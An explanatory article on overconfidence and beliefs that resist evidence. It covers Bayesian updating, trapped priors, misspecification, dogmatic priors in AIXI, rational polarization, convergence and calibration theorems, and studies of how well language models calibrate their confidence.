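# Overconfidence and ossified priors in advanced reasoners

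## What is the difference between being overconfident and being unable to update?

An overconfident reasoner is right less often than its confidence implies, while a reasoner that is unable to update doesn't change its beliefs as much as new evidence warrants. People may call either one "dogmatic", but a reasoner can have one fault without the other. Psychologists have studied both faults in people for decades. More recently, researchers have begun to look for them in large language models, whose users often rely on answers they can't check.

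### Credence and Bayes' rule

A reasoner's credence in a claim is the probability it gives to that claim. A reasoner with 95% credence that a bridge is safe thinks there is a one in twenty chance that it isn't. The prior is the credence before considering a given piece of evidence, and the posterior is the credence after taking that evidence into account. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

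Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 95% is the same as odds of 19 to 1, and 50% is the same as 1 to 1. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the evidence has no bearing on the question.

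The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) works through an example using mortality figures. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year, so the odds that a randomly chosen American died were about 1 to 114. About 57% of those who died were 75 or older, against about 5.6% of those who survived, a likelihood ratio of roughly 10. Learning that the person was 75 or older therefore raises the odds of death to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8.2%. When people with different priors have figures like these, they can still agree on the likelihood ratio, and therefore on how far each of them should update.

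### Two failures, in numbers

A reasoner is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its claims that prove true. If it holds 100 claims at 95% confidence, about 95 should prove true. If only 80 do, it is overconfident at that level by 15 percentage points. Detecting overconfidence requires a record of many claims, because even a well-calibrated reasoner will be wrong about roughly one in twenty of the claims it holds at 95%.

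Suppose a reasoner assigns a claim 95% probability, then sees evidence that is 19 times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true. It should end at 50%, because the prior odds of 19 to 1 and the likelihood ratio of 1 to 19 cancel. If it ends at 93% instead, its odds are still about 13 to 1, so it has treated the evidence as though the likelihood ratio were about 0.7, which is close to no evidence at all. Its prior is ossified, meaning that its belief moves much less than the evidence warrants. This is a mistake even if the claim is true, because the error is in how the reasoner updated.

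Over-reaction is the opposite error, in which a reasoner changes its confidence more than new evidence warrants. If the reasoner had dropped from 95% to 20%, it would have treated the evidence as four times as strong as it was.

The change in percentage points is a poor guide to whether a reasoner has updated correctly. A reasoner at 99.9%, or 999 to 1, that meets the same evidence should fall only to about 98.1%, a drop of less than two points. The reasoner that went from 95% to 93% dropped by about the same amount, but it should have dropped much further. A strong prior and an ossified one can therefore look alike from outside, but comparing the change in odds with the likelihood ratio distinguishes them.

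Judging whether someone has updated too little requires a likelihood ratio that the parties agree on. They can agree on one for a medical test with known error rates, but often not for a newspaper report or a philosophical argument, where a person who barely updates may have good reason to distrust the source. Outside controlled experiments, a charge of ossification is therefore no more reliable than the estimate of how strong the evidence was.

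### One without the other

A reasoner can be overconfident and still update correctly. Consider a quiz contestant who is 95% sure of each of her 100 answers but gets only 80 right. Whenever she gets a hint against an answer, with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 19, she drops to 50%, as Bayes' rule requires. She is still too confident, because the true odds that an answer is right were 4 to 1 before the hint. After such a hint, her answers are right only about 17% of the time.

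A person can also fail to update without being overconfident overall. An auditor gives each of 2,000 invoices a 95% chance of being genuine, and 1,900 of them are. A colleague then compares them with the suppliers' records, a check that passes 95% of genuine invoices and 5% of forged ones. It fails 190 invoices, of which 95 are genuine and 95 forged, so the auditor should now give each of those a 50% chance of being genuine. He ignores the check and stays at 95% on everything. He is right about 95% of the 2,000 invoices, so by that measure he is not overconfident, even though he has not changed his belief about the 190 that failed.

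His confidence matches his accuracy overall because he is slightly too unsure of the 1,810 invoices that passed, all but five of which are genuine. Anyone who looked only at the other 190 would call him wildly overconfident, which is one reason people confuse the two faults. A good overall match between confidence and accuracy therefore cannot rule out a failure to update. Testing for that failure requires an experiment that measures credence both before and after the evidence.

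### The nearest established terms

"Ossified prior" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. The closest concept in psychology is conservatism, the tendency to revise a belief in the right direction but by too little, which economists call underinference. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out, interpret or recall evidence in favour of what one already believes, is one process that can produce an ossified prior. A trapped prior is a belief that persists because it affects how its holder perceives new evidence. Belief entrenchment is a systematic tendency for beliefs to move further in the direction they already lean, whereas an ossified belief may not move at all. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) set out to measure entrenchment in language models.

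Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found three meanings of "overconfidence" in the psychological literature. Overestimation is rating one's own performance too highly, as when a student thinks he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too highly against others, as when a student thinks her score is the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and a range that the respondent is 90% sure contains it. These ranges contain the true figure less than half the time. By Moore and Healy's count, roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

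When a reasoner attaches a probability to each of its answers, overplacement doesn't apply, because the reasoner isn't being compared with others, and the other two senses of overconfidence merge. Moore and Healy illustrate this with a question from a 1977 experiment, which asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. A respondent who is too sure that she picked the right option both overestimates her performance on that item and is too certain of the fact. Moore and Healy regard this as a defect of research on people, because psychologists can't tell two possibly distinct tendencies apart. It matters less for language models, where the practical question is how far a user can trust the number attached to an answer, so the merged sense is the relevant one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) defines overconfidence in this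 sense as average confidence minus accuracy. The eleven models in the study, released in 2024 and 2025, stated 88% confidence on average and were right on 79% of questions, so they were overconfident by nine points.

A figure like that does not by itself prove bad reasoning. In Moore and Healy's own theory, a quiz-taker expects a score of 5 and finishes with only a rough feeling for how she did. If she is rational, her estimate will fall somewhere between her expectation and her feeling. Suppose she weights the two equally and her feeling is accurate. She will guess 3.5 on a hard quiz where she scored 2, and 6.5 on an easy one where she scored 8. She overestimates her score on the hard quiz and underestimates it on the easy one, even though she follows Bayes' rule both times. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, which were overconfident on the hardest tests and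 underconfident on easy ones. A score from one difficult test is therefore weak evidence of a general fault.

### Language models and what counts as their beliefs

A language model is a statistical model that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Large language models are neural networks, which *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes as having hundreds of billions of adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network's predictions come close to the patterns in internet text. To produce writing, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", the first token drawn might be "David" and the next "Fincher".

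A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Users first got models to produce one by asking them to work through a problem step by step. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought without being asked. A common training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, and training makes the attempts that end in a correct answer more likely. Because the reward depends only on correctness, a right answer gets the same reward whether the model gives it with unwarranted certainty or with proper doubt.

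*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that the probabilities inside a language model concern the next token, not the strength of any belief. Researchers therefore have to infer a model's credences, and Keeling and Street distinguish three ways of doing so. The first is to ask the model for a percentage. The second is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 95 of 100 answers name David Fincher, the inferred credence in Fincher is about 95%; if 40 name him, 35 name Sofia Coppola and 25 name Quentin Tarantino, it is about 40%. The third is to give the model a statement, ask "True or False?", and read off the probability of the token "True".

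Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have real credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive and warn that the methods for measuring credences might fail to track them even if they exist. He et al. use "belief" loosely, for what a model's output expresses, and have a second model rate that output on a scale from 0 to 1. They leave aside whether models believe things as humans do. This loose usage is enough for studying overconfidence and ossification, because both are defined only in terms of credences, evidence and outcomes. In this usage, a language model's belief is a credence that the model expresses or that an experimenter infers from its output.

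### Confidence in an answer and confidence in the reasoning

He et al. treat the start of a model's output as its prior and the end as its posterior, even when the model has only written out its thoughts in between, without receiving new information. Being confident in the conclusion of a long argument is also different from being confident in the argument itself. A student can reach the right answer through two mistakes that cancel, and a detective can be sure of the culprit because of a confession while still thinking her own deductions were shaky.

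The difference matters most when the argument is the answer's only support. If an argument has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being sound, and one bad step spoils the result, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%. A reasoner that reports 95% because every step looked 95% certain is overconfident in its answer, even though it judged each step correctly.

Experimenters can ask a language model for its confidence before or after its chain of thought. *CALIBER* (2026) treats the two figures as estimates of different quantities. The first estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, while the second estimates how likely this particular answer is to be correct, given how the model reached it. The second should be better informed, and it often is.

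But reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every depth of reasoning and found that their confidence rose as they reasoned more deeply. Because the test included only wrong answers, any rise in confidence counted against the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence before and after models worked through problems, without limiting the comparison to wrong answers. On logic problems, the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.341 to 0.472, and its confidence became a less reliable guide to which answers were right. In other subjects, confidence estimates often improved after solving, so the effect depends on the kind of problem.

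## How does a belief stop responding to evidence?

Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so a belief that hardly moves has only a few possible explanations. The prior odds may be so lopsided that ordinary evidence makes little difference, in which case Bayes' rule requires the belief to stay nearly where it is. The reasoner may get the likelihood ratio wrong, or leave the true answer out of the calculation. Or the reasoner may never see the evidence, having been too confident to look for it.

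### Certainty and near-certainty

A credence of exactly 0 or 1 can't change. A claim with zero probability has odds of 0 to 1, and zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Suppose a box holds two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, and a coin drawn from it lands heads ten times in a row. An observer who thought each coin equally likely to be drawn should now be 99.8% sure that it is the two-headed one, because ten heads are 1,024 times as probable with that coin as with a fair one. An observer who was certain that the coin was fair still gives the two-headed coin a probability of zero, and would do so after any number of heads.

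The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice never to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would give even a moon made of green cheese one chance in a million, because a person who gave it none would have to remain unconvinced if astronauts brought the cheese home. A reasoner can also break the rule by rounding. If it holds a claim at 99.97%, records that as 100% and starts its next update from the rounded figure, no later evidence can change its belief.

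A prior that is extreme but short of certainty still responds to evidence, but slowly. For example, a claim might start at odds of a million to one against, with each observation twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Ten observations raise the credence from 0.0001% to about 0.1%, which still looks like disbelief. Ten more raise it to about 50%, and another seven to 99%.

This count of 20 assumes that the observations are independent and all point the same way. Twenty newspapers that copied one agency report count as one observation. Real evidence is also usually mixed. If each observation comes from a test that is right two times in three, a result for the claim doubles the odds and a result against it halves them, so the reasoner needs about 60 results to reach even odds. Fewer observations are needed when the evidence is stronger, since three independent observations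 with a likelihood ratio of 100 shift the odds about as much as 20 with a ratio of 2.

### Resilience

Two people can hold the same credence and respond very differently to the same evidence. Suppose two engineers are each 99% confident that a valve will open on the next try. The first engineer's confidence is equivalent to having seen 1,000 tests, in which the valve opened 990 times and stuck 10 times. The second engineer's is equivalent to having seen only 10 tests, split in the same proportion. Statisticians describe these beliefs with the Beta distributions Beta(990, 10) and Beta(9.9, 0.1), whose two numbers work like counts of past successes and failures. The credence that the valve will open is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and each new test adds one to the appropriate count.

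| Failures in a row | First engineer, Beta(990, 10) | Second engineer, Beta(9.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 98.9% | 90% |
| 10 | 98% | 49.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 9% |

The first credence is more resilient, meaning that the same amount of new evidence shifts it less. Both engineers follow Bayes' rule exactly. Resilience is a fault only when the reasoner's evidence doesn't justify it, as when someone who has seen ten tests responds as though he had seen a thousand. We can't tell from "99%" alone how resilient a credence is.

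The last row of the table should worry even the first engineer. By his own starting beliefs, the probability of 100 failures in a row was less than one in 10^130. Anyone watching would conclude that the valve had jammed. But the engineer's calculation assumes that the valve has a fixed rate of opening, which rules out a jam, so Bayes' rule returns 90%.

### When the true hypothesis is missing

Statisticians call it misspecification when a reasoner's list of hypotheses doesn't include the true one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a reasoner considers only two possibilities, a fair coin and one that lands heads 80% of the time. It starts with even odds and sees 60 heads in 100 tosses. That result is about 4,700 times as probable with the fair coin as with the 80% coin, so the reasoner becomes 99.98% sure of the false conclusion that the coin is fair, and further tosses will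 only make it surer.

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that this happens quite generally. Under some technical conditions, a Bayesian reasoner whose list of hypotheses omits the truth will concentrate its confidence on the listed hypothesis closest to the truth. The closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation between the truth and the hypothesis. For the 60% coin, the divergence is 0.020 for the fair-coin hypothesis and 0.105 for the 80% hypothesis, so the reasoner becomes confident that the coin is fair.

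The reasoner gets no warning that the true hypothesis is missing, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with one another, and a bad one comes out ahead if the others are worse. To notice the problem, the reasoner has to check how well its leading hypothesis predicts the data on its own. A fair coin has less than one chance in a billion of giving 600 or more heads in 1,000 tosses, so that result should prompt the reasoner to look for a new hypothesis. Leaving a hypothesis out does much more damage than giving it a very low prior. If a coin with a 60% chance of heads had been on the list from the start, even as a million times less likely than the fair coin, the same tosses would have put it more than 500 to one ahead.

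### When the prior colours the evidence

The reasoners above all read their observations correctly, but with a trapped prior, the belief affects the reading itself. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described the idea in an essay and credited it to work by van der Bergh and colleagues on the precision of sensory evidence. His main example is a phobia of dogs. On his account, the brain blends raw sensation with expectation, and a person is aware only of the blend. A patient locked in a room with a calm Rottweiler is therefore terrified for the whole hour, and remembers it as another bad experience with a dog. Alexander thinks this is why therapists now start with pictures of dogs, or a puppy in a cage across a large room, which the patient can experience as safe.

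Suppose a woman is 90% sure that dogs are dangerous, and a dog is twice as likely to be calm if she is wrong as if she is right. Meeting one calm dog should lower her odds from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. But if fear makes the dog look menacing, and she counts it as equally strong evidence of danger, her odds rise to 18 to 1, or 95%. After ten calm dogs, she should be less than 1% sure that dogs are dangerous, but if she misreads them all this way, she will be more than 99.9% sure. Alexander believes that strong emotion makes this more likely but isn't required, because any reasoner that combines expectation and experience slightly wrongly could make the same mistake. He also doubts that trapped priors are completely fixed, since overwhelming evidence might still change them.

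Two decades earlier, *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) had modelled a similar process mathematically. In the model, a person wants to know which of two hypotheses is true and starts out thinking them equally likely. Signals arrive one at a time, and each points to the truth with probability θ. The person updates by Bayes' rule, but when a signal conflicts with the hypothesis he currently favours, he misreads it as support with probability q. He never misreads a signal that agrees with him, and he doesn't know that he misreads any.

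Suppose that a fraction θ = 0.6 of signals support the true hypothesis, and that a reasoner currently favours the false one. Then 40% of signals support his view, and he misreads a fraction q of the remaining 60% as supporting it too. He perceives support with probability 0.4 + 0.6q, which exceeds one half when q is above 1/6. His false belief then tends to grow stronger even though most signals oppose it. For other values of θ, the threshold is q = 1 − 1/(2θ).

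He always finds the truth eventually if he is below the threshold, but above it he may become permanently certain of the falsehood even if the signals never stop. Rabin and Schrag calculated the chance of this when each signal is right 60% of the time (θ = 0.6). It is 18% if he misreads a quarter of opposing signals, 26% for a third, 34% for a half and 38% for three quarters. If he misreads half but each signal is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 2%. If he misreads half with θ at 0.6 and starts out 60% confident in the false hypothesis, he has a 72% chance of never abandoning it.

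The model also implies that someone who long favoured one hypothesis and now slightly favours the other should be more confident in his new view than he is, because he probably misread much of the evidence for it as support for the old one. On average, though, the bias produces overconfidence, because a person has usually held his current view for most of the time he was gathering evidence.

Rabin and Schrag admit that the constant q in their model is unrealistic, and the percentages depend on the chosen values. As evidence that people do misread this way, they cite polarization experiments, in which people who disagree read the same material and move further apart. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment read studies on whether it deters murder. Supporters reported becoming more convinced that it does, and opponents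 that it doesn't. Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same accounts of the Three Mile Island accident and of a false military alert. By Rabin and Schrag's count, 54% of the supporters became more favourable and 7% less, while 45% of the opponents became more hostile and 7% less.

### What exactly goes wrong in a trapped prior?

Critics of Alexander's essay objected that correct Bayesian updating can't be trapped in this way. If the prior for polar bears in California is low, one sighting leaves them improbable but still raises the probability a little, and enough sightings will add up. The prior affects the final probability, but the likelihood ratio alone determines whether a piece of evidence raises or lowers it. On this view, the fault is double counting, as when the woman with the phobia uses her belief about dogs to decide what she saw, then treats that conclusion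 as fresh evidence about dogs.

Rabin and Schrag make the same distinction with the example of a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. She may reasonably let her opinion of the student influence how she reads it, because a strong student is more likely to have meant the right thing. But if she gives the strong student a higher mark for that reason, she mustn't then treat the mark as further proof of ability. A language model could make a similar mistake if it wrote an early verdict into its chain of thought and later treated it as an independent premise.

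Others replied that the critics had in mind a reasoner that considers every possible hypothesis, which no real reasoner can do. A limited reasoner keeps a short list and extends it only when every hypothesis on it predicts badly. Suppose the list includes "there are no polar bears here, but people often report them by mistake". That hypothesis predicts each new report fairly well, so the reasoner never considers that the bears are real, even though it counts no evidence twice.

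This reply makes the trapped prior a case of misspecification, which predicts different behaviour from double counting. Under double counting, contrary evidence strengthens the belief. If a hypothesis is missing, the belief should stay roughly level until the evidence becomes too bad to explain away, then collapse once the reasoner thinks of the alternative. The phobic patient who leaves the room more frightened than she entered fits double counting better. One critic also reported that his fixed ideas loosen after a long camping trip, though he has learnt nothing new about them, which a missing hypothesis doesn't obviously explain. That is only an anecdote, and both faults may occur.

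### When the belief prevents the test

A belief can also survive because its holder never takes the action that would refute it. The clearest example comes from the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives some prior probability to every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the actions with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build it because it needs unlimited computing power, but theorists can use it to study what a perfect Bayesian agent would do.

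Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such an agent can be dogmatic. For any policy, meaning a rule that fixes what to do after each possible history, they construct a prior that heavily favours one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever if the agent ever deviates, which they call going to hell.

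Suppose an agent faces two slot machines whose rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Machine A pays 0.1 on average. Machine B pays 0.9, but the agent starts with odds of 100 to 1 that playing B will stop all payments forever. Even if the agent assumes that B would otherwise pay the maximum of 1, it expects at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, from a pull of B, so it plays A. Each payment from A is equally probable whether or not B would stop payments, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds remain 100 to 1. The agent therefore plays A forever, even though it updates correctly and its predictions about A become very accurate.

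In the general proof, the agent abandons the policy only if it expects a reward of less than ε from continuing, and the designer of the prior can make ε arbitrarily small. Leike and Hutter stress that their priors are unnatural, so the proof shows that a Bayesian agent can have this problem, not that a typical one does. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapted the proof to further classes of environments. The construction relies on the agent fearing a future hell, so it doesn't work on an agent that cares only about its next reward. In environments where no mistake is permanent, a sufficiently far-sighted Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally.

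Exploration can correct a dogmatic prior, but it will also lead an agent into real traps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable case of AIXI's failure and names Thompson sampling as one cure. An agent using Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credence, and acts for a while as if it were true. The slot-machine player would draw "B is harmless" about once in 101 draws, try B and discover its mistake. But if an agent can't tell a dogmatic fear from a sound one, it has to risk harm to find out. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an exploring agent guaranteed to learn to act well in any computable environment, must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

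People also protect their beliefs by avoiding arguments against them. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce recalled a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper because its fallacies might turn him against free trade.

### When is it rational to resist?

Peirce accepted that free trade was the true doctrine. His friend argued that any case against a true doctrine must be misleading, and that nobody who wants the truth should expose himself to misleading evidence. It is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with this argument. Kelly (2008) discusses a general version of it in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* and traces that version to Saul Kripke. If I am justified in believing that capital punishment deters murder, I am also justified in believing that any evidence to the contrary is misleading. The puzzle is why I still shouldn't ignore such evidence when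 it turns up.

Gilbert Harman's answer, which Kelly accepts, is that the justification for dismissing contrary evidence may not last. Before the evidence arrives, I am entitled to think that any contrary evidence would be misleading. Once I have it, I may no longer be justified in the original belief, and then I have no basis for calling the evidence misleading. For example, someone who is 95% confident in a belief should expect that any contrary evidence she meets will probably be misleading. If she then meets evidence strong enough to lower her confidence to 50%, the chance that this evidence is misleading is also 50%.

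Kelly also argues that the order in which someone receives evidence shouldn't determine what they believe. Suppose two equally reliable experts disagree, and a dogmatist tosses a coin to decide which to consult first. He believes the first and dismisses the second, so the coin toss settles his opinion even though he would have had the same evidence either way. Bayes' rule avoids this problem because multiplication gives the same result in any order. The dogmatist corresponds to q = 1 in Rabin and Schrag's model, where the first signal fixes the final belief.

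A reasoner may still discount evidence from a doubtful source, and may use its existing beliefs to judge the source. Suppose a chemist is 99% sure that a sample is pure and 80% sure that her meter works. A working meter is always right, and a broken one gives readings at random. If the meter indicates contamination, the most likely explanation is that it is broken, so she should end up about 92% sure that the sample is pure and only 7% sure that the meter works. Bayes' rule requires this update, even though she may seem to an onlooker to be blaming the instrument for an unwelcome result. Her conclusion is only as reliable as her original 99%, and a reading from a new meter should carry much more weight.

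Kelly also argues that dogmatism poorly describes what people in polarization experiments do. They generally give contrary evidence more attention than supporting evidence and look harder for flaws in it. People are better at spotting a fallacy in an argument when they reject its conclusion, and the fallacies they find may be real. Kelly concludes that the resulting belief can be justified, because someone who finds a real flaw in a study should give that study less weight. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) describes him as defending selective scrutiny as practically rational.

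A belief can stop responding to evidence when its holder looks for flaws only in the evidence against it. Suppose a reader has five studies for her view and five against, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and two in every five studies contain a fatal flaw that only careful reading reveals. She checks the five opposing studies and throws out two. That leaves five against three, so a balanced set of studies has moved her odds by a factor of 4 in favour of her view. She was right to reject those two studies, but wrong to leave the supporting ones at full value, because she should have expected about two of them to be flawed as well. If she knows that she checks unevenly, she should correct for it.

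### Can the same evidence rationally drive people apart?

The critics of trapped priors said that a prior can't change the direction of an update. That is true when everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that rational people often disagree about it. The paper's simplest example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is.

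They also describe two doctors who disagree about whether a patient has disease 1 or disease 2. A test then shows high cholesterol, and each doctor becomes surer of the original diagnosis. This can happen if the meaning of the result depends on the patient's blood sugar. Suppose high cholesterol occurs in 90% of patients who have disease 1 with low blood sugar or disease 2 with high blood sugar, and in 10% of the others. Doctor A is 60% sure of disease 1 and 90% sure that blood sugar is low. For her, the result is about 4.6 times as probable under disease 1 as under disease 2, so her confidence in disease 1 rises to 87%. Doctor B is 60% sure of disease 2 and 90% sure that blood sugar is high, so the same arithmetic raises his confidence in disease 2 to 87%. A blood sugar test would show which of them had misread the result.

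Jern and colleagues found that, in general, two people who agree on how the variables in a situation affect one another can rationally change their beliefs in opposite directions only if some other uncertain factor influences the data by a route that bypasses the hypothesis. This applies whether their beliefs move apart or towards each other. Earlier simulations in Jern, Chang and Kemp (2009), *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, produced polarization fairly often among the Bayesian models considered.

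They then reinterpret the death-penalty experiment. Suppose a supporter of capital punishment thinks that most researchers oppose it and tend to find what they expect. The supporter would expect a study to find no deterrent effect whether or not one exists, so that finding carries little weight. A study that finds a deterrent effect carries more weight because it goes against the researchers' leanings. An opponent who thinks that most researchers support capital punishment will reason the other way. Both can become more confident without misreading the evidence. This undermines the claim that the experiment proves bias, but it does not show that the students actually held such views about researchers.

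This defence is also limited, because on standard Bayesian assumptions, polarization that a person can predict in her own case must be irrational, whatever her background beliefs (Dorst, 2023, *Rational Polarization*). Doctor A's case shows why. Before the test, she gave high cholesterol a 56% chance, and a low reading would have cut her confidence in disease 1 to 25%. Her confidence after the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, averages the 60% she started with. A partisan who expects to finish any balanced reading list more convinced than before therefore can't use the doctors' defence. Dorst does defend predictable polarization, but he has to reject the standard assumptions to do so.

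### When must opinions converge?

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesian reasoners who keep receiving the same evidence will come to make nearly identical predictions, provided they start by assigning zero probability to exactly the same events. Under this condition, both reasoners are certain in advance that their forecasts for everything still to come will converge.

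Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and two people start with 10% and 90% credence in the 60% coin. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the first is at 99.7% and the second above 99.99%. The gap between them has shrunk from 80 percentage points to less than one. The theorem doesn't specify how fast this convergence happens, and with weaker evidence or more extreme priors it could take longer than anyone has.

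The condition is stricter than it looks. The reasoner who considered only a 50% coin and an 80% coin gave zero probability to a long-run frequency of 60% heads. A second reasoner who allowed for a 60% coin gave that frequency some probability, so the theorem doesn't apply to the pair. If the coin is a 60% coin, they will disagree forever about the next toss, the first putting heads at 50% and the second at 60%. The theorem also assumes that both people read every observation correctly, but Rabin and Schrag's reasoner doesn't.

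Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees agreement only about future observations. Two gamblers who both think machine B is a bad bet, one at odds of 100 to 1 and the other at 1,000 to 1, will both play machine A and come to agree about its payouts. Neither will play B, so their odds on B will never change.

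## Can a reasoner judge how reliable its own reasoning is?

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), by the statistician Philip Dawid, shows that a single Bayesian must be certain that its own forecasts will prove well calibrated, just as two Bayesians who meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition are certain in advance that their forecasts will converge. Dawid's example is a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each evening and finds out the next day whether it rained. The forecaster is coherent (his credences obey the laws of probability) and updates on everything he learns. He must therefore give probability 1 to the claim that, if he forecasts about 30% on infinitely many days, it will rain on about 30% of those days in the long run.

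To see why, suppose rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and each day's error is the outcome minus the forecast. After a forecast of 30%, the error is 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't. The forecaster's own credences give an expected error of zero, whatever happened on earlier days, because he would have raised the forecast if he had expected a positive error. He therefore expects his errors to cancel over time. The standard deviation of his average error over n days is at most 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point after 10,000 days. The same reasoning applies to a subset of days, such as those that follow a rainy day, if he decides whether to include each day before knowing its outcome.

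An odd consequence of the result appears if the forecaster also names a temperature each evening that he thinks the next day's high is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. He then regards each day as an independent toss of a fair coin. If the high exceeds his figure on 80 of the first 100 days, he has seen an outcome to which he gave less than one chance in a billion, but he must still treat day 101 as a fair toss. He may have raised his figures along the way, but he can't conclude that they are still too low.

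A forecaster could try to correct bad calibration by keeping a record of his forecasts. If it rains after only 20% of his 30% forecasts, he could treat his next 30% as 20%. Dawid objected that this is incoherent, because the forecaster already knew his record when he arrived at 30%, so he would be giving one event two probabilities on the same information. But bad calibration is clearly possible, so giving it zero probability conflicts with Cromwell's rule. Dawid advised forecasters to treat their own credences as they would a statistical model, and to replace them when they clearly conflict with the facts. He admitted that this breaks coherence and doesn't guarantee better results.

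Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, was less troubled. He pointed out that coherence is a weak requirement, since someone who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and of none on the others is coherent. He also noted that no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about an infinite future. He added that Dawid's forecaster must have decided in advance how he would respond to every possible discovery, which no person could do. This last point seems to support Dawid's practical advice, because a real forecaster has not already made full use of his record and can learn something by consulting it.

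The theorem also requires feedback. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) considered forecasters who never learn the outcomes. Such a forecaster expects to be well calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if she regards them as independent. Suppose a student has to say which of two towns is further north, for 100 pairs of towns, and can't remember whether the map she studied was upside down. She gives each answer a 50% chance of being right. Her probabilities are coherent, but she knows she will get either all of the answers right or all of them wrong, so she is certain to be badly calibrated.

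### Is this certainty a kind of arrogance?

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013; "orgulity" is an old word for pride), the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that results like Dawid's count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. He considers a reasoner who sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block forever. Any finite stretch of digits is compatible with either answer, so some continuation can always change an open-minded reasoner's mind.

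An adversary can make any open-minded reasoner change her mind endlessly about whether a string of digits is periodic. He shows her digits that fit a repeating pattern until her credence that the string is periodic rises above one half, then breaks the pattern until her credence falls below one half. He then treats the whole string so far as the start of a longer repeating block and continues in the same way. Yet every such reasoner assigns a total probability of zero to the strings that would do this to her.

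Belot also shows that these strings are "typical" in a topological sense that can be illustrated with a game. Two players build a string by taking turns to add a block of digits of any length. A property is typical if the second player can guarantee it whatever the first player does. She can do so here by using each of her turns to push the reasoner's credence above one half and back below it. A person might sensibly choose the best prior she can find and still think it could fail, but on Belot's reading, Bayesianism doesn't allow that doubt.

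Elga (2015) replies in *Bayesian humility* that the convergence theorems depend on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians who reject this rule are free to doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. *Deceptive credences* (2021) objects that the modest credences Elga has in mind can allow a reasoner to become certain of a false hypothesis as the evidence grows.

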